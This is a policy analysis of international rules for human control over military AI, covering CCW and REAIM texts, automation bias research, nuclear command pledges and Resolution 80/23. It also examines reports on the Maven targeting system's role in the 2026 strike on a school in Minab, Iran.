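Campaigners and many states prefer "meaningful human control", a phrase that the British group Article 36 popularised. Bruun and colleagues think it implies that a person must constantly analyse and decide, but some of its supporters ask for less. In its *Statement to CCW GGE Consultation on Lethal Autonomous Weapons Systems* (2026), Human Rights Watch accepted either this phrase or "context-appropriate human judgment and control" and cared more about the substance than the term. It wanted states to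 prohibit any system that inherently lacks such control. A machine could still search, sort and steer, but it could not apply force in ways that its users could not understand or limit.

Robert in den Bosch, the Dutch chair of the CCW experts, introduced "context-appropriate human judgement and control" as a compromise. It suited governments such as France and Germany, which think the necessary human involvement depends on the circumstances. The draft in the GGE on LAWS's *Rolling text* (2025), which the experts had accepted only provisionally, explained the phrase through a list of measures:

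- A person assesses the legal obligations, and the weapon operates under a responsible chain of command.
- Those responsible can anticipate and control the weapon's effects, for example by limiting its types of target, area, duration and number of engagements.
- The weapon cannot significantly change its own mission parameters without human intervention.
- People can deactivate the weapon in time, or it can destroy or disable itself.
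- The weapon stays within a defined perimeter and attacks only military objects.

Within these limits, a weapon could identify, select and engage targets on its own. India and Israel questioned whether the phrase would require human control during design as well as use. Human Rights Watch objected that the drafters had removed an earlier requirement for the weapon's effects to be predictable, reliable, traceable and explainable. That was a serious loss, because limits on a weapon do little good if its users can't predict how it will behave within them.

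"Informed human agency" is not an established diplomatic term, although researchers often use similar wording. GC REAIM calls for "informed human decisions". Bode (2026), a researcher who spoke at the June exchanges in Geneva, defines human agency as the intentional capacity to act and affect outcomes. The policy brief *Human-Machine Interaction and Human Agency in the Military Domain* (2025) says that people and AI share agency when they work together, and that military practice can give more of it to the people or to the AI.

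Bode contrasts real agency with "nominal" human control, in which people appear to perform important functions but lack the time, information or cognitive capacity to do so. On this view, a machine may recommend a target, but the reviewer must be able to form a separate opinion and act on it. This is the most demanding of the six ideas for decision-support systems, because it concerns the reviewer's actual situation as well as their formal powers.

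### Whether the law already requires human judgment

Austria, Pakistan and the International Committee of the Red Cross (ICRC) hold that international humanitarian law implicitly requires human judgment and control. The case for this reading goes roughly as follows:

1. Humanitarian law places duties on states and people, not on machines.
2. Those duties include assessments that depend on circumstances, such as whether the expected civilian harm would be excessive.
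3. A machine has no legal duties and cannot answer for breaking them, so a person must make the assessments.
4. A person cannot make them properly without being able to anticipate the weapon's effects and limit them.
5. The law therefore already requires human judgment and control, even though it doesn't use those words.

The United States accepts the first premise, which also appears in the CCW draft. Its position on the next two is less clear. According to the Lieber Institute article, American diplomats argue that the law already requires human judgment about distinction, proportionality and precaution. Bruun and colleagues report that the United States considers judgment and control useful guidance for complying with the law, but not existing legal requirements.

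The two accounts are probably compatible. The United States seems to accept that people must make the legal assessments before an attack, but to deny that the law sets a separate standard of judgment and control over the weapon itself. If so, the dispute is about premise 4. The United States argued in a 2017 working paper, which it quoted in its submission to the UN on autonomous weapons, that the important legal questions are how people use a weapon "and what they expect it to do". For example, a gunner can't steer an artillery shell after firing it, but the attack may still be lawful because of what the gunner knew and expected.

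Supporters of the implicit requirement could reply that the gunner has a great deal of control, because the gunner chooses when and where to fire and the shell's effects are fairly predictable. A weapon that searches a large area for several days selects the time and place itself, and the person who launched it may know little about the conditions when it strikes. The artillery comparison therefore works only for autonomous weapons with narrow limits.

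This reply makes premise 4 convincing, but it also limits the conclusion. People need to foresee and restrict a weapon's effects. They can often do this before launch, so the argument does not show that someone must supervise the weapon throughout. Türkiye's delegate insisted on this point at the final CCW session in September 2026. According to a machine-made UN transcript, the delegate understood "control and human judgment" to set no new legal standard and not to require "constant direct human control".

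Premise 3 faces a different objection. The law requires attackers to do what is feasible to verify a target, so if a program distinguishes tanks from buses more accurately than people do, a careful commander has a legal reason to use it. This supports using the program's findings, but the commander still has to decide whether to attack. Engineers also can't test a program's assessments of proportionality the way they can test its identification of targets, because there is no set of correct answers to compare them with.

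If Austria is right, lawyers who review a new weapon should already reject one that leaves no room for human judgment and control, and a commander who uses it may be breaking the law. If the United States is right, an army may drop a particular control whenever it can comply with the law by other means, unless a new treaty forbids that. The experts' final report affirms that compliance requires human control and judgment, according to Human Rights Watch's *UN Talks on Killer Robots Ends with Calls for Negotiations Growing* (2026). But Türkiye's statement shows that governments can accept such wording without agreeing on its legal effect.

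### A thousand targets a day

An invented example shows how much the phrases differ in practice. Suppose the officer's program now proposes 1,000 buildings a day, or one every 86 seconds, and a reviewer must approve each strike before it goes ahead. If five reviewers are on duty around the clock, each has about 7 minutes per target. With twenty, each has about 29 minutes.

These figures are generous because they leave no time for breaks. With eight-hour shifts, the army needs 15 people to keep five on duty around the clock, and 60 to keep 20 on duty. If it has only five people, each working one shift a day, they have less than two and a half minutes per target.

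A proper check might include looking at separate imagery, finding out who has recently entered the building and estimating how many civilians are inside. If that takes half an hour, five reviewers can check 240 targets a day and twenty can check 960. The remaining targets would have to wait or be checked less thoroughly.

| Phrase | Five reviewers (7 minutes) | Twenty reviewers (29 minutes) | What would clearly breach it |
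|---|---|---|---|
| Human responsibility | No breach | No breach | Nobody answers for the strikes |
| Responsible human chain of command | No breach | No breach | The program runs outside any commander's authority |
| Appropriate levels of human judgment | No answer | No answer | Reviewers have no opportunity to exercise judgment where the state itself considers it necessary |
| Meaningful human control | Probably breached | Unclear | Reviewers cannot understand or limit what they approve |
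| Context-appropriate human judgement and control | Probably does not apply | Probably does not apply | The army removes the reviewers and sets no limits on the weapon |
| Informed human agency | Probably breached | Depends on their information | Reviewers lack the time, information or capacity to disagree |

Responsibility and the chain of command do not depend on the number of reviewers. The army could replace all twenty reviewers with one exhausted lieutenant and still name the commander responsible for the strikes.

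"Appropriate levels" does not establish how much review is enough, because each state decides what is appropriate. A government could argue that 7 minutes of review is enough for an isolated radar station but too little for an apartment block, though the phrase does not require it to make this distinction. The Lieber Institute article suggests supplementing the American standard with minimum review protocols and stricter requirements for high-risk functions. With a minimum protocol, an inspector inside the armed forces could at least determine that a particular review had been too short.

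The CCW draft's "context-appropriate" standard has the most detailed list of measures, but the draft covers only weapons that identify, select and engage targets "without intervention by a human operator in the execution of these tasks". Because reviewers approve every strike, the army can argue that its system falls outside the draft, even if it keeps only one reviewer, who spends 86 seconds on each building. If it dismissed that reviewer, it would have to limit the area, duration and number of attacks. The draft does not specify how much a person must do to count as intervening.

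Informed agency best addresses the reviewers' situation, though it doesn't specify a number of minutes either. Seven minutes may be plenty for a tank in an open field, but twenty-nine may be too few if the reviewers see only the program's own summary, because they would have no other information to contradict it. Bode recommends that users be able to cross-check the output against other data and intelligence, and to send their concerns back to the developers.

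The timing of a review matters as well as its length. The ICRC's *Working Paper Submitted to the CCW Group of Governmental Experts* (2026) gives the example of a civilian bus that carries soldiers for a while and then returns to civilian use before the strike. A reviewer could spend half an hour on Monday and correctly judge the bus to be a military target, but that judgment would be wrong by Wednesday if the bus had returned to civilian use. Someone has to check such targets again shortly before the attack.

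### An interceptor, a ranking tool and a logistics planner

A defensive interceptor gives its crew far less time. A missile flying at 300 metres a second and first seen 20 kilometres away reaches a ship in 67 seconds, and several may arrive together. The crew has to use most of its judgment beforehand, in deciding whether to switch the system on, which directions to cover, and what speed and flight path mark an object as a threat. The crew also needs to know whether airliners are nearby.

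If meaningful control requires a person to decide on every shot, the interceptor doesn't meet that standard. The context-appropriate standard suits this case much better, since the crew can limit the targets, area and duration and turn the system off. The ICRC's proposals would also allow the interceptor, because they would prohibit autonomous weapons that target people and restrict the rest to objects that are military by nature, which the ICRC says include missiles. According to Izumi Nakamitsu, the UN's disarmament chief, the GC REAIM report contains a red line against AI that autonomously selects and engages targets. Taken literally, that would rule out the interceptor, which seems a poor result for a system that protects a crew from missiles.

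In another variation, the program ranks 1,000 intelligence reports by importance instead of recommending targets. Analysts read the top hundred carefully and decide what they mean. Every visible step involves human judgment, but a report that a family has moved into a suspected command post may rank 700th and go unread. The phrases about the use of force barely apply, because the tool selects reports rather than targets, but informed agency is still at issue because the analysts don't know they are missing information. They could partly correct for this by regularly reading a random sample of the low-ranked reports.

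An AI system that assigns trucks and fuel needs less supervision than one involved in the use of force. The phrase "appropriate levels of human judgment over the use of force" doesn't cover it, and requiring human control over every delivery would be absurd. The Declaration's language on the chain of command still applies, because the Declaration covers all military AI. For most deliveries, it is probably enough that a quartermaster checks the plan each morning and can change it. More supervision might be needed if the system also allocated ambulances or blood supplies, because an error could then kill people without any use of force.

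### What automation bias means for human review

Rules that rely on a reviewer assume that the reviewer will catch some of the machine's mistakes. Automation bias weakens that assumption because it leads people to accept wrong answers. It can also make them less likely to use and maintain their own expertise, as the Australian National University noted in its submission to the UN on military AI. Reviewers might therefore become worse at checking the longer they work with a program.

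Holbrook and colleagues tested the problem in *Overtrust in AI Recommendations About Whether or Not to Kill* (2024). In two experiments, volunteers briefly saw a series of images marked as enemies or civilians, then had to identify one of them without its mark. A robot gave its opinion, and the volunteers could change their answer before deciding whether to fire. The robot's disagreement was random, yet the volunteers reversed their decision in most cases where it disagreed, and their accuracy fell from about 70% to about 50%, the level of chance.

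The volunteers were not soldiers and had very little time to look at the images, so the result does not show how a trained reviewer would perform with half an hour and several sources, and is more relevant to the reviewer with 86 seconds. The experiment does show that people may give up a correct judgment because a machine disagrees, so it is risky to rely on their presence alone as a safeguard.

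Training may not solve this as easily as measure G of the Declaration implies. In *Bending the Automation Bias Curve* (2024), Horowitz and Kahn asked 9,000 adults in nine countries to identify aircraft, with advice from either a person or an AI system. Those who knew least about AI were slightly inclined to distrust it. People with a little more knowledge tended to rely on it too much, and the effect levelled off among the most knowledgeable. The study compared members of the public with different backgrounds and did not test a training course, but it suggests that a short introduction to a targeting program could lead reviewers to trust it too much.

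A fairly accurate program may be especially hard to supervise. If 10% of the 1,000 daily targets are wrong, a reviewer who approves everything without looking is right 900 times a day. Careful reviewers will also agree with the program most of the time, so a high approval rate does not by itself prove negligence. Even if reviewers do well and catch 80 of the 100 errors, 20 wrong targets still get through each day, or 600 a month.

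The 10% figure comes from reports about Lavender, an Israeli program that generated lists of suspected militants in Gaza. The Lieber Institute article repeats reports that Lavender had that error rate and that operators spent about twenty seconds on each name. These figures are second-hand, and the Israeli military has disputed such accounts. At that speed, a single reviewer could approve all 1,000 targets in the invented example in about five and a half hours, and the army could truthfully say that a person had approved every strike.

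A rule that only requires human approval is weak. A minimum review time would improve it only partly, because a reviewer can spend 29 minutes and still simply agree with the machine. Requiring a separate source of information would help more, as would letting reviewers reject a target without justifying the delay. A cap on the number of targets per reviewer would keep people from rushing to match the program's speed.

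Armed forces could test the reviewers as well as the software by adding targets they know to be wrong, counting how many the reviewers approve, and removing them before any strike. They could also compare ordinary records of how often reviewers reject targets with the program's error rate in tests. If the program proposes 1,000 targets a day and tests show that 10% are wrong, but reviewers reject only 1%, they are approving at least 90 wrong targets a day. Neither the Declaration nor the REAIM texts ask states to measure whether human review catches errors.

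## Pledges to keep nuclear and other military decisions in human hands

The United States, the United Kingdom, France and China have all stated publicly that people will control the decision to use nuclear weapons. This is the closest they have come to a clear rule against delegating a type of military decision to AI.

The decision to use nuclear weapons is easier to keep in human hands than an officer's choice of which buildings to strike. It is extremely rare, it belongs to a few people at the top of a government, and hardly any leader would want to hand it to a machine. Governments can therefore easily promise that a human will give the final order. It is harder for them to agree on rules for the software that produces the warnings and options a leader uses to decide.

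### How the pledge developed

In a working paper for the 2022 review conference of the Nuclear Non-Proliferation Treaty (NPT), the United States, the United Kingdom and France jointly promised "human control and involvement for all actions critical to informing and executing sovereign decisions" on nuclear use. The treaty recognises five nuclear powers and commits its other members not to acquire nuclear weapons. In October 2022, the Pentagon promised in its Nuclear Posture Review to keep a human "in the loop" for the same actions.

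The United States included nearly the same wording in the February 2023 version of the Political Declaration, but it was gone by November. Washington still supported the pledge in 2024, when it endorsed the Seoul Blueprint, which repeats it. The wording may have been dropped because governments that want to abolish nuclear weapons disliked a text that treated using them as a sovereign decision. This is a guess, but it is consistent with the Seoul Blueprint's added statement that the clause is without prejudice to the goal of a world free of nuclear weapons.

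China did not endorse the Blueprint. Two months later, on 16 November 2024, Presidents Joe Biden and Xi Jinping met in Lima and affirmed the need to "maintain human control over the decision to use nuclear weapons". China evidently accepts the principle, so it probably had another reason for not endorsing the Blueprint.

| Text | Who supported it | What people must control |
|---|---|---|
| NPT working paper, 2022 | United States, United Kingdom, France | All actions critical to informing and executing the decision |
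| Political Declaration, February 2023 | United States | The same |
| Political Declaration, November 2023 | Over 50 states by 2024 | No nuclear clause |
| Seoul Blueprint, September 2024 | About 60 states | The same as in 2022 |
| Biden–Xi understanding, November 2024 | United States, China | The decision to use nuclear weapons |
| Resolution 80/23, December 2025 | 118 states | Nuclear command, control and communications systems |
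| A Coruña text, February 2026 | 40 states by late February, 45 on the Spanish foreign ministry's later list | No nuclear clause |

The Lima wording is narrower than the 2022 formula because it leaves out "informing". If a program sorts satellite data, identifies an apparent attack and recommends a response, a president who accepts the recommendation still controls the decision. Under the 2022 formula, people must also take part in the critical steps that lead up to that decision.

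### Resolution 80/23

Austria, El Salvador, Kazakhstan, Kiribati, Malta and Mexico proposed the first UN General Assembly resolution on AI in nuclear command, according to the Assembly's record of the draft. All six belong to the Treaty on the Prohibition of Nuclear Weapons, which no nuclear-armed state has joined. Anduiza (2026), in *Latin America's Long Game*, connects Latin America's efforts to keep AI out of nuclear command with the 1967 treaty that made the region a nuclear-weapon-free zone.

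The resolution concerns command, control and communications systems: the sensors, networks and procedures through which leaders learn of an attack and send orders to their forces. In UN General Assembly's *Possible risks of the integration of artificial intelligence* (2025), states agreed on four numbered paragraphs:

1. The Assembly "demands" human control and oversight of these systems, with or without AI, until states have eliminated nuclear weapons.
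2. It urges nuclear-weapon states to publish policies affirming that their systems will remain under human control and "will not autonomously initiate decisions on the use of nuclear weapons". They should also explain how they put this into practice, voluntarily and without prejudice to national security.
3. It stresses the need for common understandings and confidence-building measures, which states should develop in disarmament forums.
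4. It puts the subject on the Assembly's provisional agenda for 2026.

"Demands" is a strong verb for the Assembly, which only "encourages" states in its 2024 resolution on military AI, but the paragraph is still a recommendation. The second paragraph may not cover every nuclear-armed country. Diplomats normally use "nuclear-weapon States" for the five that the NPT recognises, so India, Israel, North Korea and Pakistan could argue that the request does not apply to them.

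The Assembly adopted the resolution on 1 December 2025 by 118 votes to 9, with 44 abstentions. Six of the nine opponents have nuclear weapons: France, Israel, North Korea, Russia, the United Kingdom and the United States. The other three were Argentina, Burundi and the Central African Republic, according to the United Nations. RSIS (2026) reports that China, India and Pakistan abstained, so none of the nine nuclear-armed states voted in favour.

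The First Committee had earlier approved the draft by 115 votes to 8, again with 44 abstentions. That vote almost certainly took place on 31 October, when France explained its position "after the vote", although the Arms Control Association dates it to 6 November.

Reaching Critical Will records separate votes on only two paragraphs. One, in the preamble, covered the technical weaknesses of AI, including malfunctions, intrusion, automation bias and hallucinations (false outputs that a model presents as fact). The other put the subject on the 2026 agenda. The demand for human control did not get a separate vote. Such a vote would have forced the United States, the United Kingdom and France either to support a UN demand or to vote against something very close to their own promise.

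As of 5 December, there is no public record of a successor resolution from the 2026 session. The agenda item allowed states to propose one but did not require them to. That year's NPT review conference failed to address the connection between AI and nuclear weapons, according to Arms Control Today's *Emerging Technologies and the NPT* (2026).

The members of the ban treaty returned to the subject at their first review conference. On 4 December 2026, 75 countries there called on all nuclear-armed states to keep their weapons under human control (Lederer, 2026, *UN conference warns nuclear nations against AI use*). All nine nuclear-armed states boycotted the conference, so the appeal came only from governments without nuclear weapons. Fewer countries made the appeal than had voted for the resolution.

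### Making the pledge and rejecting the resolution

In a joint explanation of their votes, France, the United Kingdom and the United States objected that the resolution "does not sufficiently reflect the potential benefits" of AI, and then repeated their 2022 pledge. The objection is accurate, since the resolution mentions benefits only for disarmament, such as better verification, and does not mention that AI might make early warning more reliable. But this seems a weak reason to vote against a text whose central demand they largely share, when they could have abstained.

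The difference in scope is a better reason. A government that promises human control over a decision can still automate much of what comes before and after it, whereas the resolution covers whole systems. For example, a military network might reroute messages automatically when a relay station fails, because waiting for a person's approval could cut off the leadership in an attack. The phrase "control and oversight" is loose enough to allow this, but officials may worry that other governments will later interpret it more strictly.

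A state that makes its own pledge can also decide what the pledge means and how much to disclose. Under the resolution, the state would publish a policy, explain how it works and face further discussion at the UN. Nuclear planners have some reason for secrecy, since an enemy who learned how orders reach the missiles would know what to attack. But the exception for national security meets much of that concern, and a government could describe its principles without revealing how it transmits orders.

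The nuclear powers and many of the resolution's supporters also disagree about disarmament. A rule that people must decide whether to use nuclear weapons could suggest that using them is acceptable if a person makes the decision. Zimbabwe (2025) insisted that its vote in favour was not "a license for any use or threat of use of nuclear weapons". The sponsors dealt with this concern by writing "pending the total elimination of nuclear weapons" into each of the first three numbered paragraphs. Governments that rely on nuclear deterrence are unlikely to welcome that phrase, although the three Western powers did not cite it as a reason for rejecting the resolution.

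Abstaining suited China, which did not have to endorse a UN demand on its arsenal or vote against a text that cites its own statement with Biden. India has less obvious reason to fear the rule. *The UNGA Blueprint on AI in NC3* (2026), by two researchers at the Indian think tank ORF, finds little sign that India will automate its nuclear command in the short to medium term, because political leaders keep close control of the weapons. But the researchers also want India to upgrade its command systems and avoid rigid doctrines while its rivals adopt AI, which is an argument against accepting limits early.

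These positions are consistent, but they leave each nuclear power as the only judge of whether it has kept its word.

### A human decision based on a machine's warning

A president could keep the Lima pledge in full and still start a nuclear war by acting on a false warning from an AI program. Suppose a satellite detects heat from what may be missile launches, and an AI program compares the signal with radar data and wrongly reports that an attack is under way. Advisers pass the warning to the president, who has a few minutes to decide and orders retaliation.

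Alice Saltini of the European Leadership Network, a security policy think tank, has compared how people in the United States, China and Russia write about AI in nuclear command. In her comparison, which ORF reproduces, people in all three countries discuss using AI for early warning and to support commanders' decisions. Some Russian sources also mention using it to plan retaliation. Chinese experts have warned against trusting AI too much.

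This is evidence more of interest than of deployment, which governments keep secret. But *AI and nuclear command control and communications P5 perspectives* (2024) reports that the nuclear powers already use some AI techniques in these systems. It regards deep learning, the method behind today's most capable models, as a larger and different problem. Deep-learning models learn patterns from examples, and there are no examples of a real nuclear missile attack. Engineers would have to train and test a warning program on simulations, missile tests and space launches before relying on it to detect a real attack.

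Good software could still make false alarms rarer. European Leadership Network's *Assessing the implications of integrating AI in nuclear decision-making systems* (2025) points out that many of the benefits and risks are closely connected, because both depend on the technology's characteristics. Some invented numbers show how:

- The program examines 10,000 suspicious signals a year and mistakes one in 100,000 for an attack. On average, it raises a false alarm every ten years.
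- A real attack occurs once in a thousand years, and the program always detects it.
- Over a thousand years, there are about 100 false alarms and one real one.

An alarm is therefore about 99% likely to be false, even though the program classifies 99.999% of signals correctly. If engineers make it ten times more accurate, ten false alarms remain for each real one, and an alarm is still about 91% likely to be false. The improvement is well worth making because it removes 90 false alarms for each real one, and any of them could lead to disaster. But a president who has not heard a false alarm in decades may be readier to believe the next one. The odds would also change in a crisis, when a real attack is more likely and everyone already expects the worst.

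Critics also worry about speed. Braulio Fausto, a Mexican diplomat, warned in November 2026 that AI could shorten the time for decisions and leave fewer chances to calm a crisis, according to *Experts Warn Against AI Risks, Rising Defense Budgets on Nuclear Weapons* (Karim, 2026). Fast software alone would not necessarily shorten that time, and could lengthen it. An intercontinental missile takes about 30 minutes to arrive. If analysts need five minutes to assess a launch and the forces need ten to carry out an order, the president has 15 minutes to decide. A program that assesses the launch in one minute would give the president 19.

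Fausto's warning is more convincing once both sides have the technology. If each government thinks the other can find and attack its missiles more quickly, it may feel that it has to act first, and the president might feel unable to use the extra four minutes. ORF describes this danger and says that a shorter decision cycle and less human oversight make misperception and miscalculation more likely.

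Human judgment can catch a false warning of nuclear attack, as it did in the Soviet Union in September 1983. The duty officer Stanislav Petrov received a satellite warning of five American missiles and reported a false alarm, partly because he expected a real attack to involve far more. Sunlight reflected from clouds had triggered the warning. Petrov had doubts about the new system, and he could judge the warning implausible because he knew how many missiles it had reported. If a program had combined all the data into a single message that an attack was 97% certain, he would have had less information for judging whether the warning was real.

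The 2022 formula covers this case better than the Lima wording, because assessing a warning is surely an action "critical to informing" the decision. People would have to be involved in that assessment, although "involvement" could mean only forwarding the program's result. To make their involvement meaningful, a government could require analysts to see the original sensor data and to confirm an attack through a second source that doesn't use the same software. If enough of its weapons would survive an attack, for example on submarines, it could also plan to wait until warheads have landed, which would remove the deadline that makes a mistaken warning so dangerous.

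### The Global Commission's proposal

In 2025, the Global Commission recommended a binding agreement that only people may authorise the use of nuclear weapons. The leading powers could base it largely on existing commitments. The United States and China have already agreed on the principle, and the United Kingdom and France have made a broader promise. Russia would be the most important absentee, because resolution 80/23 mentions no similar pledge from Moscow. A treaty would be harder for a new government to drop quietly than a summit statement, and breaching it would be unlawful.

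Verification would be the main obstacle to a treaty. Inspectors can count missiles, but they can't tell from outside a bunker whether a person or a program produced a warning, and no nuclear power is likely to let foreigners examine its command software. According to ORF, non-nuclear states are concerned that mistrust deepens because it is hard to check how far AI has spread through these systems. A treaty without inspections could still be useful if it covered a practice that every party wants to avoid, such as launching without a human order.

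A treaty that covers only the authorisation of use would not prevent the mistaken retaliation described above, because the president did authorise it. To address that case, the parties would also need rules on warning, such as the requirement for a second source. Those rules would affect how armed forces work, so they would be much harder to negotiate than the principle.

### The Trump–Xi talks of November 2026

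Presidents Donald Trump and Xi Jinping discussed AI in Shenzhen in November 2026, but accounts differ on what they agreed. Trump said both sides saw a need for some "joint guardrails" but gave no details. China said the two countries should keep AI "always under human control", according to Catherine Thorbecke's December 2026 article *The AI arms race has a new front*.

The US Treasury secretary, Scott Bessent, went further and said the leaders had agreed that humans must always be involved in military decisions made with AI. Voice of America noted in its November 2026 report *US, China leaders agree on human control of military SI...* that no written statement released after the talks included this agreement. By contrast, both governments included the Lima understanding in their published accounts, and the General Assembly could quote it a year later.

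If Bessent's description is accurate, the understanding is broader than the one from Lima because it covers all military decisions made with AI, including those of an officer who approves strikes on buildings as well as those of a president. But it is weaker, since being involved in a decision is less than controlling it. An officer who approves a target every 86 seconds is involved, and arguably so is a crew that switches on a missile interceptor and lets it fire by itself. Without a written text, neither government has to say whether it accepts these interpretations, and China has not publicly confirmed that it agreed to anything specifically about military decisions.

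An arrangement from an earlier summit may be more practical. In September 2026 the United States announced a dialogue with China on AI and a channel for AI incidents, as Axios reported in *U.S. and China agree to 'super intelligence' dialogue amid AI tensions*. If officials could use that channel to ask about an unexplained missile warning, a president with 15 minutes to decide would have a source of information independent of the program. It is unclear whether the channel covers nuclear systems.

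## Whether endorsement has changed what armed forces do

Governments say the REAIM texts have influenced their policies, but there is almost no public evidence that endorsing those texts or the Political Declaration has changed how armed forces use AI in operations. In the case with the most public detail, the United States, which wrote the Declaration, used AI to help choose thousands of targets in its 2026 war on Iran. On the first day of the war, its forces hit a primary school in the city of Minab.

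### What governments report

The main evidence of any effect comes from *The Global Prism of Military AI Governance* (Afina, 2026), UNIDIR's summary of five regional consultations that the REAIM hosts organised in 2025. Government representatives reported that the Call to Action and the Blueprint had informed national strategies, and that REAIM discussions had informed legal reviews of new weapons. One state had set up a unit in its armed forces to ensure that military AI complies with humanitarian law. Many African strategies dated from 2024 and 2025, and participants credited REAIM's 2024 consultations with encouraging that work.

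These are governments' own accounts. The summary rarely names or counts the states, and usually attributes a practice to "a number of" participants. South Korea and Spain, which have both hosted summits, paid for the study. Its figures come from an exercise in which participants ranked the assurances they would want when buying military AI in a fictional scenario, so they show preferences rather than practice. No published survey appears to count how many endorsing states have carried out the measures, or to compare endorsing states with those that did not endorse.

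Such a comparison would be difficult anyway, because policy can lead to endorsement as well as result from it. Afina reports that states with an existing policy on AI found it easier to endorse the summit texts, while some states without one gave that as a reason for not endorsing. Endorsers would therefore be more likely to have policies even if endorsement had no effect. Participants also cited India's national AI strategy, although India has endorsed neither the Declaration nor any summit text. Governments around the world have been writing AI strategies since chatbots became popular in late 2022, and many would probably have done so without REAIM.

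### Practices older than the texts

Among the leading military powers, most of the principles predate the Declaration, which the United States based on its own policies. NATO adopted its principles of responsible use in October 2021, and the British defence ministry published its own in June 2022. Even if British forces are found to test their systems and train their operators, the Declaration can't be credited with either practice unless it is known when and why the practice began. South Korea and the Netherlands described their practices in private at the Declaration's 2024 plenary, so outsiders cannot tell which were new.

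### Maven in the war on Iran

The American company Palantir builds the Maven Smart System, which analyses data from satellites, drones, radars and intelligence reports to identify potential targets. The system grew out of Project Maven, which the Pentagon started in 2017 and Google left in 2018 after its employees protested, according to CSIS's *What Is Maven Smart System, and What Does It Do?*. Users can plan a strike in minutes rather than hours or days by clicking and dragging within a single program, according to Semafor's *Humans — not AI — are to blame for deadly Iran school strike*.

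*AI Plays Major Role in the War on Iran* (Klare, 2026) reports that, according to senior officials, the Pentagon relied on Maven to identify high-priority targets in Iran and to help choose the weapons. By these accounts, Maven is a decision-support system, so a ban on autonomous weapons would probably not affect it.

The war began on 28 February 2026. *How Trump's Iran war was betrayed by AI* (O'Connor, 2026) reports that American and Israeli forces struck more than 1,000 targets in the first 24 hours with Maven's help, and 13,000 within a month. The first day's pace matches that of the invented officer's program, but no public figure exists for how many people reviewed the real targets or how long they took.

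In March the Pentagon made Maven a "program of record", which gives it long-term status and is meant to secure its funding. *America's AI War Has No Civilian Stop Rule* (Hudson, 2026) reports that by March or soon afterwards, Maven had supported almost all of about 13,500 American strikes.

### The strike on the school in Minab

At about 10:45 on the first morning, cruise missiles hit the Shajareh Tayyebeh primary school. The local prosecutor counted 156 dead, including 120 pupils, according to Crust News' *Hegseth Buries the Minab School Report Until After the Midterms* (2026), an article strongly hostile to the Trump administration. A UN fact-finding mission counted 157, including 123 children, and other totals reach about 180. The prosecutor's list includes 73 boys, although many reports describe the school as a girls' school.

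The school stood less than 100 yards from an Iranian Revolutionary Guard naval base. It had been inside the base's perimeter until a wall went up between 2013 and 2016, according to an Amnesty International analysis of satellite images that Air Force Times cites. By 2026 the school had its own website.

President Trump first blamed Iran for the strike. On 11 March, The New York Times' *US at fault in strike on Shajarah Tayyebeh school in Iran* reported that a preliminary military inquiry had found the United States responsible. The Associated Press (2026) reported that the administration still had not directly accepted blame more than 120 days after the strike.

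Most of what is known about how the school became a target comes from unnamed officials and sources who spoke to different news organisations. Their accounts fit together roughly as follows:

1. The Defense Intelligence Agency's records still listed the school building as part of the base.
2. An analyst questioned that as early as 2019, but the military kept revalidating the site as a target, according to a letter from Senator Tim Kaine's office. The Los Angeles Times attributed the failure to a missed note and to systems that did not exchange data, as The Decoder recounts.
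3. Maven included the site in its recommendations for the first day. Some staff at Central Command, which ran the campaign, trusted those recommendations too much. This comes from Bloomberg's sources, whom EconoTimes' *Petraeus Says He Believes Human Made Final Call in AI-Assisted Minab Strike* (2026) cites.
4. The Pentagon's target-development platform repeatedly warned users to verify old intelligence again, but officials ignored the warnings for the sake of "expediency". Three sources told CNN this, according to The New Arab's *US ignored intelligence warnings before deadly Minab school strike, report reveals* (2026).
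5. Specialists in preventing civilian harm did not assess the site before the strike. Bloomberg linked their absence to staff cuts and to decisions that had changed their role.

If these accounts are right, people made the original mistake years before the war, and the software passed it on. For this reason, Semafor's sources blamed people rather than AI. Semafor adds that reviewers with outdated information would have had little reason to doubt the target unless they compared old and new satellite images. That defence is weaker if their own software prompted them to check.

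But the software may still have contributed. Forces that work through a target list in days have less chance to notice a wrong record before they act on it than forces that take months. Even if only one record in a thousand were wrong, 13,000 targets would include 13 mistakes. Larry Lewis, a former Pentagon adviser on civilian harm, told O'Connor that civilian casualties often result from unchallenged false assumptions, and that AI that merely copies existing military tasks can speed up such errors.

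### What the companies and the Pentagon say

Palantir says there is no evidence that its software was at fault, according to Outlook India's September 2026 article *Outdated Intelligence, Stale Imagery*. This is compatible with the officials' accounts, because software that works as designed can still recommend a school as a target if its data list the school as a base.

Maven reportedly ran Claude, a language model made by the American AI company Anthropic, at the time of the strike. The Decoder cites earlier reports that Claude suggested about 1,000 targets on the first day, but The New York Times states that it does not directly create targets and instead helps to identify points of interest for intelligence officers. Anthropic's chief executive, Dario Amodei, said in June that a human makes the final decision and that he did not know what role, if any, Claude had played at Minab, according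 to The Next Web's *Anthropic's CEO says he doesn't know if Claude was used* (2026). If Amodei did not know, a supplier's promise to monitor military use of its model may mean little once the model runs inside another company's product on military networks.

The Pentagon has not answered the question publicly. In March, Defense Secretary Pete Hegseth's office referred questions about AI's role to Central Command, which declined to comment, according to The Philadelphia Inquirer (2026). More than 120 House Democrats asked that month whether Maven had identified the school as a target. In October the retired general David Petraeus said he believed a person had made the final decision, but he was not reporting the inquiry's findings.

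Investigators gave their findings to Central Command in April, according to Egypt Independent. Bloomberg Government's *Iranian Girls School Investigation Near End, Centcom Chief Says* (2026) reported that the command's head, Admiral Brad Cooper, said on 19 May that the full investigation was "coming to an end". In October, Bloomberg's sources said that senior officials planned to hold the report until after the midterm elections on 3 November. The sources also said that the report blames flawed intelligence, old imagery and overreliance on AI. The Pentagon had not released it by 26 November, according to O'Connor.

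Others have drawn legal conclusions without it. Human Rights Watch's *Iran* (2026) argued in March that the use of outdated intelligence showed a failure to take all feasible precautions. In September the UN mission found reasonable grounds to believe that the United States had committed a war crime at Minab. News reports differ on which crime, possibly because the mission also examined a strike on a sports centre. EconoTimes quotes a finding of an attack on a civilian object, while Anzalone (2026), in *UN Report*, quotes a finding of an indiscriminate attack. The State Department said it did not consider the mission's report credible.

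### Which of the Declaration's measures apply

At least six of the ten measures are relevant to the strike. The table is based on the officials' accounts, which only the unpublished findings could confirm.

| Measure | What press reports suggest | What an outsider would need to see |
|---|---|---|
| B: legal compliance and protection of civilians | Specialists in civilian harm did not assess the site | The procedure for assessing targets and the reasons for departing from it |
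| E: appropriate care | Officials ignored warnings about old data | A log of the warnings and of who dismissed them |
| F: auditable data and documents | Investigators traced an analyst's missed note | Whether auditors could also trace Maven's recommendation |
| G: training against automation bias | Some staff trusted Maven too much | Training records, and how often staff rejected recommendations |
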